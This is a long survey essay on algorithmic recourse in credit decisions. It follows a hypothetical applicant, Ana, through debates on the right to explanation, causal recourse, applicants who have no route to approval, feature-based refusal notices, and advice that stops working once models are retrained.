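Even when a refusal is justified, the work of reversing it may fall on those least able to do it. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) gives the example of test scores, which are easier to raise for students who can afford tutoring and several attempts. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), Budde, Majumdar and colleagues used artificial loan data to simulate what happens when people can change fewer things than a system assumes. The system treated four features as changeable: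 income, savings, and the size and length of the loan. One method recommended only profiles at least as likely, given the data, as the applicant's own. It found successful advice for 96% of applicants when they could change all four features, 54% when they could change two and 22% when they could change one. A less strict method succeeded for 84% of those with one changeable feature, but only about a quarter of its recommended profiles met the first method's likelihood requirement. The researchers chose the changeable features at random, so the results don't measure how many real applicants face these limits.

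Favourable decisions may also be limited in number. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) points out that research usually treats recourse as involving one person and one decision-maker, although many people may be seeking the same outcome. If the bank can fund only 100 loans and gives 200 applicants good advice, half of them will still be left without a loan.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano anticipate the objection about burden and reply that society can reduce insecurity and improve recourse at the same time. They add that recourse already exists but is unequally distributed: wealthy people pay lawyers to clear their parking tickets, and powerful people use connections to get their children into prestigious universities. But the people in these examples get someone to set the decision aside or make an exception, rather than changing themselves to satisfy a rule, so the examples support wider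 access to appeals better than they support advice. A stronger reply is their suggestion to count how often the easiest route exceeds the limit on burden. A high count would be evidence that the problem lies with the system, which needs reform, and not with its applicants.

### Whose goals the advice serves

A decision-maker can also use advice to steer people. Ustun and colleagues illustrate their method with a flipset that includes opening a savings account and a retirement account, and a bank that sells both has an interest in recommending them. The bank may also have many true counterfactuals to choose from, which gives it more room to steer. Advice can be paternalistic even when the bank gains nothing from it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh point out that a recommendation to cut "non-essential" spending depends on somebody's view of what is essential, and that person might consider church donations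 or family gatherings a waste.

Several proposals would give applicants more say. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want panels of affected people and outside experts to decide which features count as actionable. Budde and colleagues would ask each person beforehand which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. Ana could then rule out unsuitable advice, but the bank would still decide what earns points. Without advice, she would still be influenced by the bank's formula and would have to guess what was in it.

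*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* extends the worry to how people come to want the outcome at all. The paper calls recourse research a major advance, but objects that recourse usually begins after the target, such as credit, admission or a job, is fixed. It uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term "opting" to mean facing a transformative and often irreversible decision while knowing what one is giving up. People may instead drift into such a change in small steps, without noticing that they are committing themselves. The illusion arises when an AI system makes a path look freely chosen while weakening people's ability to question where it leads.

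Suppose Ana was thinking of leaving her job to retrain as a nurse. The advice to stay another eight months is sound if she wants the loan, but it also makes staying look like progress, and she may turn down a training place without weighing what she is losing. The objection has less force when the loan serves a goal she has already thought through, as in Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's example of the car and the job. It also doesn't justify replacing advice with explanations, because Ana could know the bank's whole formula and still not have asked herself whether to stay. The paper therefore describes both explainability and recourse as necessary but insufficient.

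It proposes that systems disclose what they cannot predict and which values they assume, and that guidance reflect how much room people have for mistakes. It also proposes that institutions record the assumptions behind their recommendations and help people return to paths that earlier guidance led them to abandon. On that view, if the bank's advice proved misleading, the bank might owe Ana some help getting back into nursing, as well as another look at her application.

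## The case that people are owed reasons, and the case for checking institutions instead

Advice on how to meet a bank's standard doesn't tell the applicant why the bank has that standard. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that decision-makers owe people that reason too. Others think explanations to individuals cost too much and achieve too little, and would rather have experts test whole systems.

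### A right based on self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) makes the best-known argument that people are owed reasons. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Their colleague Sarah Bax asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

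Vredenburgh says that people in this position lack informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. This ability matters most where some people make rules for others who cannot realistically avoid the institution. Private firms can be such institutions, because going without a job or credit is so harmful that people have little choice about taking part. Vredenburgh counts a claim to explanation as a right only if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

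The three abilities call for two kinds of explanation. To plan, Ana needs a causal explanation, which states the bank's rule and what generally leads people to satisfy it. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from a counterfactual about the model because it concerns what causes people to repay loans rather than what would have changed one output. To influence the rule or challenge its use, Ana needs a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. American agencies already give something similar when they invite public comments on a proposed rule. Without such reasons, many people asked whether internet providers should treat all data equally would not know what to consider.

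One objection is that people need only evidence that something went wrong, which is easier to provide than reasons. Vredenburgh replies that laypeople often cannot recognise such evidence. For example, some employers use credit scores when hiring. A rejected applicant may learn that her score counted against her but not that the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, which it probably measures badly. In Vredenburgh's main case, the rejected job applicant Kyle Behm had help that most applicants lack, because his father was a retired lawyer who saw grounds for a complaint in a personality-test result.

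### What Ana could do with a reason

Suppose the bank tells Ana that £10,000 more income would have been enough. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk points out that people have to take such a statement on authority. They can decide whether to act on it, but they can't use it to judge the procedure behind it.

Now suppose the bank explains why it gives points for years in a job. It treats a recent second job change as a sign of risk, because people who move often are more likely to lose their income. Two years ago, Ana left agency work for a permanent contract. The bank has recorded the move and applied its rule correctly, but she can argue that the reason doesn't fit her case, since the move made her income safer. She can also question the rule by asking whether the bank's evidence separates people who moved to better contracts from people who lost their jobs. If she had been given only a counterfactual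 about one more year in the job, she would have learned that time in the job mattered, but not what the bank took it to indicate, so she would have had to guess what to argue against.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023), an opponent of that right, imagines a lender that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The lender might value a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing, or only because it tends to accompany wealth. The same counterfactual would be true in either case, so the applicant needs the lender's reason to tell them apart. The second basis is arguably less fair and could entrench existing inequality.

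The difference matters more when people cannot realistically ignore the advice. Pamuk describes American systems that estimate a child's risk of harm at home, and imagines them giving parents counterfactuals. Parents might learn that they could keep their child if they stopped drinking, had mental health treatment or moved house. They would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk accepts that correct advice would give parents more power to keep their child, but it would also give the state more power over their private lives, especially in poor families, which child protection disproportionately affects.

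### Comparing the basis of a decision with one's own judgement

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the computer scientist Solon Barocas made a related argument in 2018. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, an explanation helps people contest a decision when they can compare the explanation with their own sense of what should matter. For example, a woman might learn that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances of approval. She would expect the opposite, so she has some reason to suspect the model. But Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such a conflict shows only that there is an error somewhere near her case.

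Pamuk uses Selbst and Barocas's distinction between two obstacles to this kind of judgement. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous or complex for people to inspect, and nonintuitive if people can see what it relies on but not why that should matter. A counterfactual can overcome the first obstacle without removing the second. If a system rates a child as high-risk because of a parent's postcode or shopping habits, telling the parent this does not help them judge whether the rating is appropriate.

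Selbst and Barocas rely on people's own intuitions, but Vredenburgh's credit-score example suggests that people often also need the decision-maker to explain why a factor is relevant. The decision-maker may be unable to explain this. Suppose a model gives Ana a lower score because she applied at night, and the bank knows only that night-time applicants have defaulted more often. The bank can report the correlation, and Ana can object that the time of day has nothing to do with her finances, but neither can say whether the correlation reflects anything relevant about her. Pamuk acknowledges that officials and AI experts may be in the same position as the public here.

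Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that understanding why a decision is correct serves fairness, trust and contestation better than seeing how the algorithm works. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) likewise argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who contest a decision need to know its rationale. On these views, publishing Ana's formula would not be enough, because it would show that "years in current job" has a weight of 3 without explaining why those years should count.

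### Whether self-advocacy is the right basis

Some supporters of explanation think self-advocacy is the wrong interest for Vredenburgh to start from. Cordasco and Véliz argued in 2026 that explanations can support self-advocacy only if they are true and open to independent checks. These requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover what matters as they go, instead of applying criteria fixed in advance, so a general duty to give full explanations would make those decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy cannot support a general right by itself, and that legality, fairness and trust justify full explanations where organisations do owe them. The objection probably applies more to an employer choosing an unusual candidate for a new role than to Ana's bank, which scores everyone with the same fixed formula.

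Huang and Grote list Samuel Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) and Grant, Behrends and Basl's *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025) among works that look for a more basic ground than self-advocacy. For Dishaw, justifying an algorithmic decision to someone requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision, so showing Ana that the bank's model is reliable overall would not be enough. Grant, Behrends and Basl focus on whether the decision-maker gave the person proper consideration. On their approach, a bank could wrong Ana by how it reached its decision, even if she never intended to appeal or reapply.

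Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), treat contesting a decision as a right that needs its own procedures. Ana's reply about her permanent contract is useless if nobody at the bank has to consider it. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process, and adds that an appeals process does little for people who don't know whether they should appeal.

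### The problem of cost

Vredenburgh devotes much of her argument to a dilemma about the cost of explanations. An explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what they need, while a detailed one may be usable only by experts and people who can afford to hire one. Tailoring explanations to each person might help, but could cost decision-makers too much.

She proposes that decision-makers describe their rules in general terms and give people access to free experts and advocates. She argues that a general description is often enough, and gives the example of an Australian system that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, although many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight,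 and so to have claimed too much while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could challenge their debts without a detailed account of their own case.

The experts would help where the rule alone is not enough. When Indiana piloted automated welfare decisions, denial notices gave the reason as "failure to cooperate". Before the pilot, applicants could have called a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing. Vredenburgh thinks caseworkers could also collect complaints and so notice patterns that no single applicant could see.

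The Australian case is good evidence that a general rule can reveal errors, but its rule was a simple calculation. For a complex model, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler one that imitates it and using the simpler model's rules as the explanation. If the imitation agreed with the original in 95% of 10,000 people's cases, the other 500 people would receive a rule that implies a different decision from the one they got. Pamuk adds that the experts who build such imitations choose which parts to represent closely, and can use that choice to hide problems. These experts often come from the companies that supply the original systems.

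Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified rule can give people an illusion of understanding. When a high-stakes decision imposes harms or distributes entitlements, she would therefore prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply with the rules. For other benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations, as long as everyone competing for them is equally able to understand the criteria. Honoring the right to an explanation would then mean giving up some accurate models as well as paying for staff.

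### The case for testing whole systems

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, doubted early on that individual rights would help much. They thought giving meaningful information about an algorithm's logic was more technically feasible than people assumed, but warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which the information provides only the illusion of a remedy. Privacy law had already unreasonably burdened ordinary people by expecting them to enforce their own rights. Edwards and Veale wanted to keep those rights but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

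Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo argued in 2025 that most people could not use explanations of algorithms. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, interpreting the explanations correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Grote and Paulo favour a medical model, under which Ana could trust an independently approved system without understanding credit scoring, just as she can take an approved medicine without understanding pharmacology.

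Taylor raises three objections to a right to explanation. First, complex systems may not reliably yield even a statement of which factors made the difference. Second, it may make no more sense to ask a machine for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained on someone. Third, the right would require far more openness than anyone ever expected of actuaries or bank managers, and an overhaul of banking, medicine, government and other sectors. She recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, for instance, that justifies a response, whatever the reasons behind it.

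Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reach a similar conclusion. They examine several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right to an explanation of the whole system, and argue that each is superfluous, impossible to fulfil or not the best way to achieve what its supporters want. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to expose an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

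Taylor's objection about machines is the least convincing of these, because Ana's question is for the bank. Somebody there decided to use the model, chose what it should predict and set the threshold. Taylor accepts that an algorithm might reflect its owner's reasons, but replies that companies often keep these secret. That secrecy is a reason to judge a company by its results in the meantime, but it does not show that the company should be allowed to keep its reasons secret. Taylor grants that one could reasonably ask for them if the company became more open. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) suggests that organisations could also keep reasons available by giving AI supporting roles in which someone can still explain the decision, and avoiding uses that leave people merely checking its outputs.

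### The double-standard argument

In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that calls for explainable AI may hold machines to a higher standard than people. They reviewed evidence that human decision-making is often opaque too, and suggested that critics of algorithms overestimate how transparent humans can be. A bank manager who refused Ana might have given her a respectable reason without knowing that her accent or the time of day had influenced the decision.

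This is a strong argument against requiring decision-makers to describe the exact process that produced a decision. It has less force against Vredenburgh, who distinguishes people's motives from the considerations that justify their actions and says that accountability does not usually require knowing the motives. A manager who tells Ana that a second job change is a sign of risk may be wrong about what influenced the decision. Ana can still check whether the consideration is relevant, whether it applies to her and whether the bank applies it to others.

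Vredenburgh also avoids the double standard by applying her right to any institution that needs informed self-advocacy to be fair and legitimate, whether or not it uses algorithms. To show that institutions could manage this, she points out that the law already requires reasons in several areas and that British guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and records of the reasons for any action. But the breadth of her proposal strengthens Taylor's objection that it would require an overhaul. Taylor agrees that being hard to implement does not by itself defeat the right, but thinks it means the right's defenders need a stronger case.

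Pamuk argues that it is reasonable to treat automated decisions differently from human ones in some ways. People can no longer plead their case in person, and the links between inputs and outputs are less likely to make sense to them. Following a counterfactual can also reinforce the model's patterns and make the system harder to reform. The first concern applies only where the organisation has removed human contact, so a bank could address it by keeping someone available to hear Ana's case.

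### What system-wide checks leave the individual to do

Huang and Grote mainly object that the institutional proposals remove the individual's agency. Even if an independent body approves the bank's model, Ana cannot use that approval to show that the bank was wrong to refuse her. Grote, with Huang, therefore now defends a larger role for affected people than the medical model gives them.

The comparison with medicine is also weaker than it seems. A patient who reacts badly to an approved drug can usually notice and stop taking it, but a wrongly refused applicant may leave no trace in the bank's results. The bank can measure how many of its borrowers default, but it cannot directly measure how many of the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator could have the bank lend to a random sample of people below the threshold to find out, though somebody would have to bear the losses.

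Auditors also need to know which groups to compare. They might check whether the bank treats men and women equally without thinking to check people who have moved from agency work to permanent contracts. Complaints like Ana's are one way to find such groups. The institutional proposals could use these complaints, especially Edwards and Veale's proposal for agencies that act for users. But people can complain about a bad reason only if they have some idea what the reason was.

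Testing and reasons can work together. Vredenburgh describes how American discrimination law uses statistical patterns to decide when an employer must justify a hiring practice. Under one rule of thumb, a hiring rate for a protected group that is 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group is a warning sign. If an employer hired half the men who applied but only 35% of the women, the ratio would be 70%. Employers don't have to explain every rejection under this approach, but it would not help a woman if an employer with good overall figures made a single bad decision in her case.

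Pamuk also combines the two by asking governments to justify their systems to the public. They would explain what a system is meant to optimise, how well its developers trained it to do so, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society. Citizens could then challenge choices that a counterfactual holds fixed. But Pamuk is concerned with governments, which voters can hold to account. Ana has no vote over how her bank is run, so she would depend on a regulator to demand the justification and act on it.

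### What each side would have to show

Supporters of a right to reasons would have to show that people who receive reasons get more wrong decisions corrected than people who receive only counterfactuals. They would need to test this with as much expert help as institutions could realistically provide, and check that the stated rules match the model's decisions in the disputed cases. Vredenburgh's legal examples show that some institutions can afford to give reasons, but they don't show what it would cost to provide an adviser for everyone a lender refuses.

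Supporters of institutional checks would have to show that the checks find most wrong decisions and that somebody then corrects them for the people concerned. Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that explanations are rarely indispensable also needs numerical evidence. If one in a thousand of two million refusals were wrong in a way that only an explanation would reveal, 2,000 people would be affected. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can serve the original aims of explanation, which include protecting people's autonomy.

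Evidence about errors could settle only part of the dispute. If reasons matter only because they help people correct mistakes, they matter little when a system makes almost none. But on a view like Dishaw's, the bank would have to tell Ana why it refused her even if its decision was right.

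## Whether people can do what the advice says

Any advice the bank gives Ana should describe something she can do. Suppose it tells her, truthfully, that £10,000 more income would have been enough. She finds a job that pays £40,000 and applies again. Her income now adds 8 points instead of 6, but her years in the job have gone back to zero, so her score falls from 8 to 4 even though she followed the advice.

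### Features and actions

Barocas and colleagues use almost the same case to show that features do not map neatly onto actions. People can increase their income only indirectly, such as by changing jobs, asking for a raise or working more hours, and these actions can alter other features too. The counterfactual describes someone who earns £40,000 and has been in her job for two years, but Ana may have no way to meet both conditions at once.

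| What Ana does | Income | Time in job | Open debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a new job at £40,000 | £40,000 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Refused |
| Takes a new job at £70,000 | £70,000 | 0 | 1 | 10 | Approved |
| Gets a £5,000 raise after four months | £35,000 | 2 years 4 months | 1 | 10 | Approved |
| Waits eight months | £30,000 | 2 years 8 months | 1 | 10 | Approved |

If Ana stays with her present employer, a raise half the size the bank mentioned would be enough, because she gains points for time in the job while she waits for it. If she changes jobs, the new one would have to pay £70,000. She cannot work out either figure from a counterfactual about income alone, and she may not know that the bank counts years in a job. Barocas and colleagues warn that people can fail because nobody told them what to leave unchanged.

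They also question the assumption that training data can show which change is easiest. A rescaled distance shows how unusual a change is among applicants, but the effort needed to make that change varies from person to person. If an applicant could qualify either by getting a raise, which would take six months of gruelling work, or by staying in the job for six more months, they might as well wait, but someone who needs the money this month cannot.

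A change made to satisfy the bank also affects the rest of a person's life. In one of their examples, someone who wants to move to a job with better health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current job just because a lender values long employment. The side effects can also be good. A higher income is useful beyond one loan application, so Ana might sensibly prefer a raise even if waiting would be easier.

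To take all this into account, the bank would need to know about Ana's health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because advice that respects people's choices may require intruding on their privacy, which is itself part of their autonomy. They acknowledge that people willingly tell lawyers private things in return for good advice. But a lawyer has a duty to act in the client's interest, and a lender generally does not.

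They also point out that advice usually assumes that the outcome is yes or no, that the model will stay the same over time, and that it rewards every step in the recommended direction. But a model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so someone who waited too long would lose the advantage. And a borrower who would accept only a low interest rate learns little from advice on how to qualify for a high one.

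### From the nearest profile to the cheapest action

Karimi and colleagues deal with the dependencies between features by having the computer search for interventions. They write the causal model as a set of equations for how each feature depends on other features and on background factors particular to the person. An intervention sets a feature to a new value and overrides the equation that normally determines it. The downstream effects are the resulting changes in other features, which are still determined by their own equations.

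Instead of the nearest profile that the model would approve, Karimi and colleagues look for the cheapest action:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x_A) = 1

Here A is an action, and x_A is the person's profile after the action and all its downstream effects. As before, h is 1 for approval.

In their main example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has only $200,000. Either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000 would have been enough, and the balance is the nearer of the two. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that the balance equals 0.3 × salary plus a personal amount. The calculation then has three steps:

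1. Work out the personal amount from the applicant's record: $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance: 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The lender's total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough. The new profile is further from the original than the one with $5,000 more in the bank, because both features have changed. But the applicant had to act on only one of them, and by Karimi and colleagues' measure, doing so takes about half the effort of saving the extra $5,000.

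They prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual will, in general, produce the profile it describes only if no other feature depends on the changed ones. If other features do, the person would have to hold them in place, which may be difficult or impossible. For example, a farmer who moves a rice paddy uphill for better growing conditions cannot stop the air from getting colder.

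A causal model also separates features that nobody can change from features that people can change only indirectly. Ana could not set her own credit score, for instance, but it might rise if she saved more.

Her new job is a single action that changes two features, her income and her years in the job. An equation in which any rise in income resets her years in the job would be wrong, because a raise from her present employer does not reset them. Karimi and colleagues recognise actions that change several features at once but leave them for later work, so their method as it stands does not fully cover the most vivid example of the objection.

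They tested the method on German credit records, using 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Advice based on the nearest profile required 39% more effort on average than the easiest action when the model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as Ana's bank does, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Under the usual approach, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten his repayment period. However, the researchers measured effort as a share of each feature's range, a measure with the weakness that Barocas and colleagues identified. They also estimated the causal equations from the same kind of records, so the reductions in effort are real only if those equations are right.

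### When nobody knows the causal model

Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known. A bank's records show that people with higher salaries tend to have more savings, but not whether Ana would save more if her salary rose. Beretta points out that, in general, more powerful causal tools need stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test, and so apply to fewer situations. He also argues that causal advice should account for how long actions take to take effect.

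Karimi and colleagues reply that this is a problem for anyone who recommends actions. Advice to change one feature while the others stay the same also rests on the causal assumption that the features are independent or that keeping the others fixed takes no effort. That assumption is false for Ana's job change. The reply weakens the claim that simple counterfactuals are a safer basis for advice, but it doesn't make a badly estimated causal model more trustworthy.

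Avoiding some of the most damaging mistakes takes much less knowledge. Wachter and colleagues suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career, so that the counterfactual describes a realistic possibility. Ana's bank can know without a statistical study that changing jobs would reset her years in the job to zero. It could tell her that she needs £10,000 more *from her present employer*, or list the features she should not change.

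### People with no way to change the result

Links that hold by definition are also enough to identify some people whom no advice could help. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this based on limits that apply to everyone. For example, an applicant cannot add two years to the age of a bank account without getting two years older.

The test lists every profile a person could reach within these limits, known as the reachable set, and runs the model on each one. If the model rejects them all, the person has no recourse. In Ana's earlier example, the limits allow three incomes, four lengths of time in the job and two debt counts, which makes 24 profiles. With the 7-point penalty for her old default, the bank would refuse all 24. Ustun and colleagues' integer program could prove that a person has no recourse only for linear models, while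 this test works for any model. But it requires features with a limited number of values, so the researchers had to sort quantities such as income into bands.

Sometimes it is possible to show, without running the model, that an applicant could get approved. Suppose that 100 people in the bank's records repaid their loans and that eight of them have profiles Ana could reach. Any model that refuses fewer than eight of those 100 people must approve at least one profile she could reach.

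Kothari and colleagues applied the test to three consumer-credit datasets, with 5,842, 1,000 and 120,268 people. They fitted a logistic regression and two models that each combine many decision trees (XGBoost and a random forest). The table shows the share of refused people who had no recourse.

| Records | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
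| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

These figures probably understate the problem for the models tested, because real applicants face personal limits as well as the ones that apply to everyone. The figures are not estimates for real lenders, because the researchers did not have those lenders' models. On the HELOC records, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants about equally well, but the random forest left many more people without recourse. A lender could therefore leave fewer people without recourse, with little or no loss of accuracy, by checking for this before it chooses a model.

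Existing methods for generating advice often hid the problem. Two of them, including the integer program, gave between 2.2% and 57.7% of refused people advice that broke one of the universal limits. When the integer program's only constraints were that some features take whole numbers and some can move in only one direction, it appeared to find a route for about 99% of the people refused by the logistic regression on the HELOC records, but 22.2% of those refused had no route. Kothari and colleagues consider this kind of error more harmful than finding no advice, since it may go unnoticed until an applicant tries to follow the impossible advice.

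A lack of recourse can also be self-perpetuating, because someone who can never get approval has no way to produce evidence that the model was wrong.

### Notices that name the wrong features

American lenders who refuse credit must list their main reasons, and they often choose these reasons by feature importance. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) examine whether a rejected applicant could use such a list to get approved. They give each feature a responsiveness score, the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval.

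Under the limits used earlier, and without the old default, Ana's debt has a responsiveness score of 1, because repaying it is the only possible change and it works. Time in the job scores 2/3, because eight or twelve more months would be enough but four would leave her with 9 points. Income scores 0, since the most she could add is £5,000, which also gets her only to 9. Feature importance gave income and time in the job 6 points each, so a notice based on it might well direct her to income. But the responsiveness score ignores effort, so debt scores highest although waiting is easier for Ana. Cheon and colleagues suggest versions that take effort into account.

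They used the same three sets of records and produced notices with up to four features each, as American regulators recommend. The table shows the results for logistic regression, with features chosen by SHAP, a standard measure of importance. All figures are shares of the people refused.

| Records | No route to approval | Could succeed by changing one feature | Had to change several | SHAP notice named no feature that would help by itself |
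|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% | 77.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% | 100.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% | 46.8% |

The last column is only partly due to SHAP, because 59% of refused people in the HELOC records could not have succeeded by changing any single feature. The other 41% could have, but only 22.7% of all refused people received a notice that named a suitable feature. The SHAP notices therefore named no suitable feature for nearly half of the people who had one. With LIME, another common method, the share was more than four-fifths. Removing unchangeable features such as age from the SHAP notices raised the 22.7% only to 29.7%, because a feature that people can change may still make no difference to the result.

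The share of people without a route again depended on the model. On the HELOC records, 53.1% of refused people had no route under Cheon and colleagues' XGBoost model, compared with 22.3% under Kothari and colleagues' XGBoost model. The two teams' results for the other two types of model were identical, so the difference probably comes from how each team fitted XGBoost.

Even a responsive feature may be a poor guide if the notice doesn't say how far to change it and in which direction. In a further test with unbanded data, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66%, but not at 55%, and again at anything below about 50%. Another applicant, who earned $4,100 a month, could have gained approval through a change in income only by earning at least $581 less. Cheon and colleagues' model learned this relationship from real records, although Barocas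 and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that an actual credit model would learn one like it or that anyone would allow it to. A lender could prevent this by requiring that the score never fall as income rises, but it would have to check for the problem.

When nothing a person can do would change the decision, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. Alerting them is sensible, but the person may still need the explanation if they suspect discrimination. The lender could explain the refusal and tell the applicant that they can't reverse it, which would at least save them the effort of trying.

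### What happens when limits differ between people

Limits that apply to everyone leave out the circumstances that stop a particular person from acting. In the simulations by Budde and colleagues, far fewer people received successful advice when they could change fewer features, but the average effort the advice required rose only slightly, because the average covered only successful advice. A lender that monitored effort alone would see little sign that most people who could change only one feature had received nothing useful.

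Budde and colleagues also simulated people who could change all four features but ranked some as harder to change than others. Using these rankings did not reduce the share who received successful advice. The method recommended one of the hardest changes to 61% of people when it ignored the rankings, and to between 39% and 49% when it used them, depending on how heavily it weighed them. So it is much easier to accommodate people's preferences than limits on what they can change. If a form lets Ana say that a change is hard but not that it is impossible, the bank may still recommend it.

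Asking people about their limits also partly answers the autonomy paradox. Ana could rule out a change of job without telling the bank that she is caring for a parent. Budde and colleagues assume that people will answer truthfully, since a false answer would only get them worse advice. They recognise that some people might exaggerate their limits if those with few options received outside help, such as government support.

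Ignoring limits on what each person can change can also hide unfairness between groups. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so that it had no connection with income, savings or any other feature. They then let each person change only two features, and made white people much more likely to be able to change their income and savings. Racial groups differed in how much effort the advice required and how realistic the recommended profiles were, and non-white women fared worst. An audit that assumed everyone could change all four features would have missed these differences. Because the researchers built the inequality into the simulation, the results don't show how large such gaps are among real borrowers.

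### What a comparison of 27 methods measured

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods that a lender could use to generate advice, on four datasets and four types of model, with up to 50 refused cases in each test. It measured validity, the share of cases in which a method found a profile with the desired outcome. It also measured how far that profile was from the original, how many features changed, how closely the profile resembled real people in the data, and how long the method took to run.

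No method was best on every measure. On one set of credit records with a linear model, some methods changed a single input on average, while four others changed all 20. Several of those four are designed to give advice that still works if the lender updates its model, which makes the list of changes longer. Results also depended on the type of model. On criminal-justice records, one method succeeded in every case with a linear model and in none with a neural network, while another's success rate fell from 100% to 38%.

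Ahmed and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results published by the methods' inventors. For one method, all 32 figures came within 15% of the originals, but for another only 36 of 72 did. A lender would be unwise to choose a method based on its original paper alone, or on tests with a simpler model than the lender uses.

The comparison is less useful for judging whether people can follow the advice. Ahmed and colleagues describe their distances as stand-ins for what is achievable, call for studies with people, and have yet to integrate causal methods fully. Their measure of validity is based on how the model responds to the recommended profile, not on whether anyone can reach it. A profile with £40,000 a year and two years in the job changes only one feature and would count as a complete success for Ana, even if she could earn £40,000 only by taking the new job that leaves her with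 4 points.

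## Whether the advice still works after it has been followed

Suppose Ana's employer raises her salary to £40,000 while she has two years in the job and one open debt. She now has exactly the profile the bank described and scores 10, but the bank has since raised its threshold from 10 to 11, so it refuses her again. She would have just passed with 11 if she had instead gained an extra year in the job, or passed by one point with 12 if she had repaid the debt. All three pieces of advice were correct when the bank gave them, since each led to a score of at least 10.

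Recourse is valid if following the advice leads to the favourable decision. Most methods check this against the model in use at the time of the refusal. But the bank will judge Ana's second application using whatever model it has and whatever her record shows at that time, perhaps alongside applications from other people who have followed the same advice.

### Retraining on new data

Lenders refit their models as new data arrive, which changes the weights. Ordinary recourse methods look for the easiest change that works, so they tend to leave people at or just past the threshold, where a small shift in the model can reverse the approval. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made an early attempt to measure how often this happens. They trained a model on one set of records, generated advice for the people it refused, and trained the same type of model on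 a second set. They then counted how many of those people the second model would refuse if they followed the advice.

They used American bail records from 1978 and 1980, student records from Jordan and Kuwait, and German credit records from before and after coding errors were corrected. The table shows the share of advice that failed for five of their six types of model when they generated it with Wachter and colleagues' method.

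| Type of model | Bail, 1978 to 1980 | Students, Jordan to Kuwait | German credit, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 66.0% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 76.5% | 36.8% |
| XGBoost | 0.5% | 57.1% | 23.7% |
| Smaller neural network | 91.4% | 50.0% | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |

Both logistic regressions on the bail records were about 95% accurate, yet the second refused almost every profile that the first would have approved, so bad modelling does not explain the failures. Advice from a causal model also failed on the German records, 96% of the time with a random forest but never with logistic regression. The student figures are the weakest evidence about retraining, because they cover only about 250 students and a school would rarely replace its model with one from another country.

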